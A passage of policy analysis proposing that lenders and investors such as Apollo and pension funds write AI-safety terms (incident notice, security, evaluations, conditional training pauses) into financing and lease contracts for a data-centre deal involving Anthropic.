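Pension funds might also ask for safety conditions. Rosenbacke and colleagues want large investors to ask AI developers who has the power to stop a dangerous decision, and to publish which developers answer. The AI Now Institute suggests divestment, which could protect pensioners' savings, but funds that sold their holdings could no longer ask for anything as lenders.

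Apollo is in the best position to propose a safety term, because it led the lenders and also controls the SPV that signs the lease. It could propose the same term in both the loan and the lease before other investors joined. Anthropic and Broadcom would have to agree, and Apollo would have to accept slightly less certainty than Latham advertised for the first deal.

The notice and security terms would be the easiest to try in the next XPV deal. They put little burden on the developer, protect investors as well as the public, and do not tie construction funding to a new kind of test. The evaluation term could be added in a later deal, once the evaluators had shown that they could finish on time.

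A stronger duty, such as pausing training after a serious warning, would have to be designed so that it doesn't penalize the first developer to sign. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that binding stops take effect only when a set number of developers have accepted them. The XPV program is meant to serve both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a pause clause in Anthropic's lease could stay inactive until OpenAI signed a similar one. Lawyers would have to check whether the arrangement complies with antitrust law.
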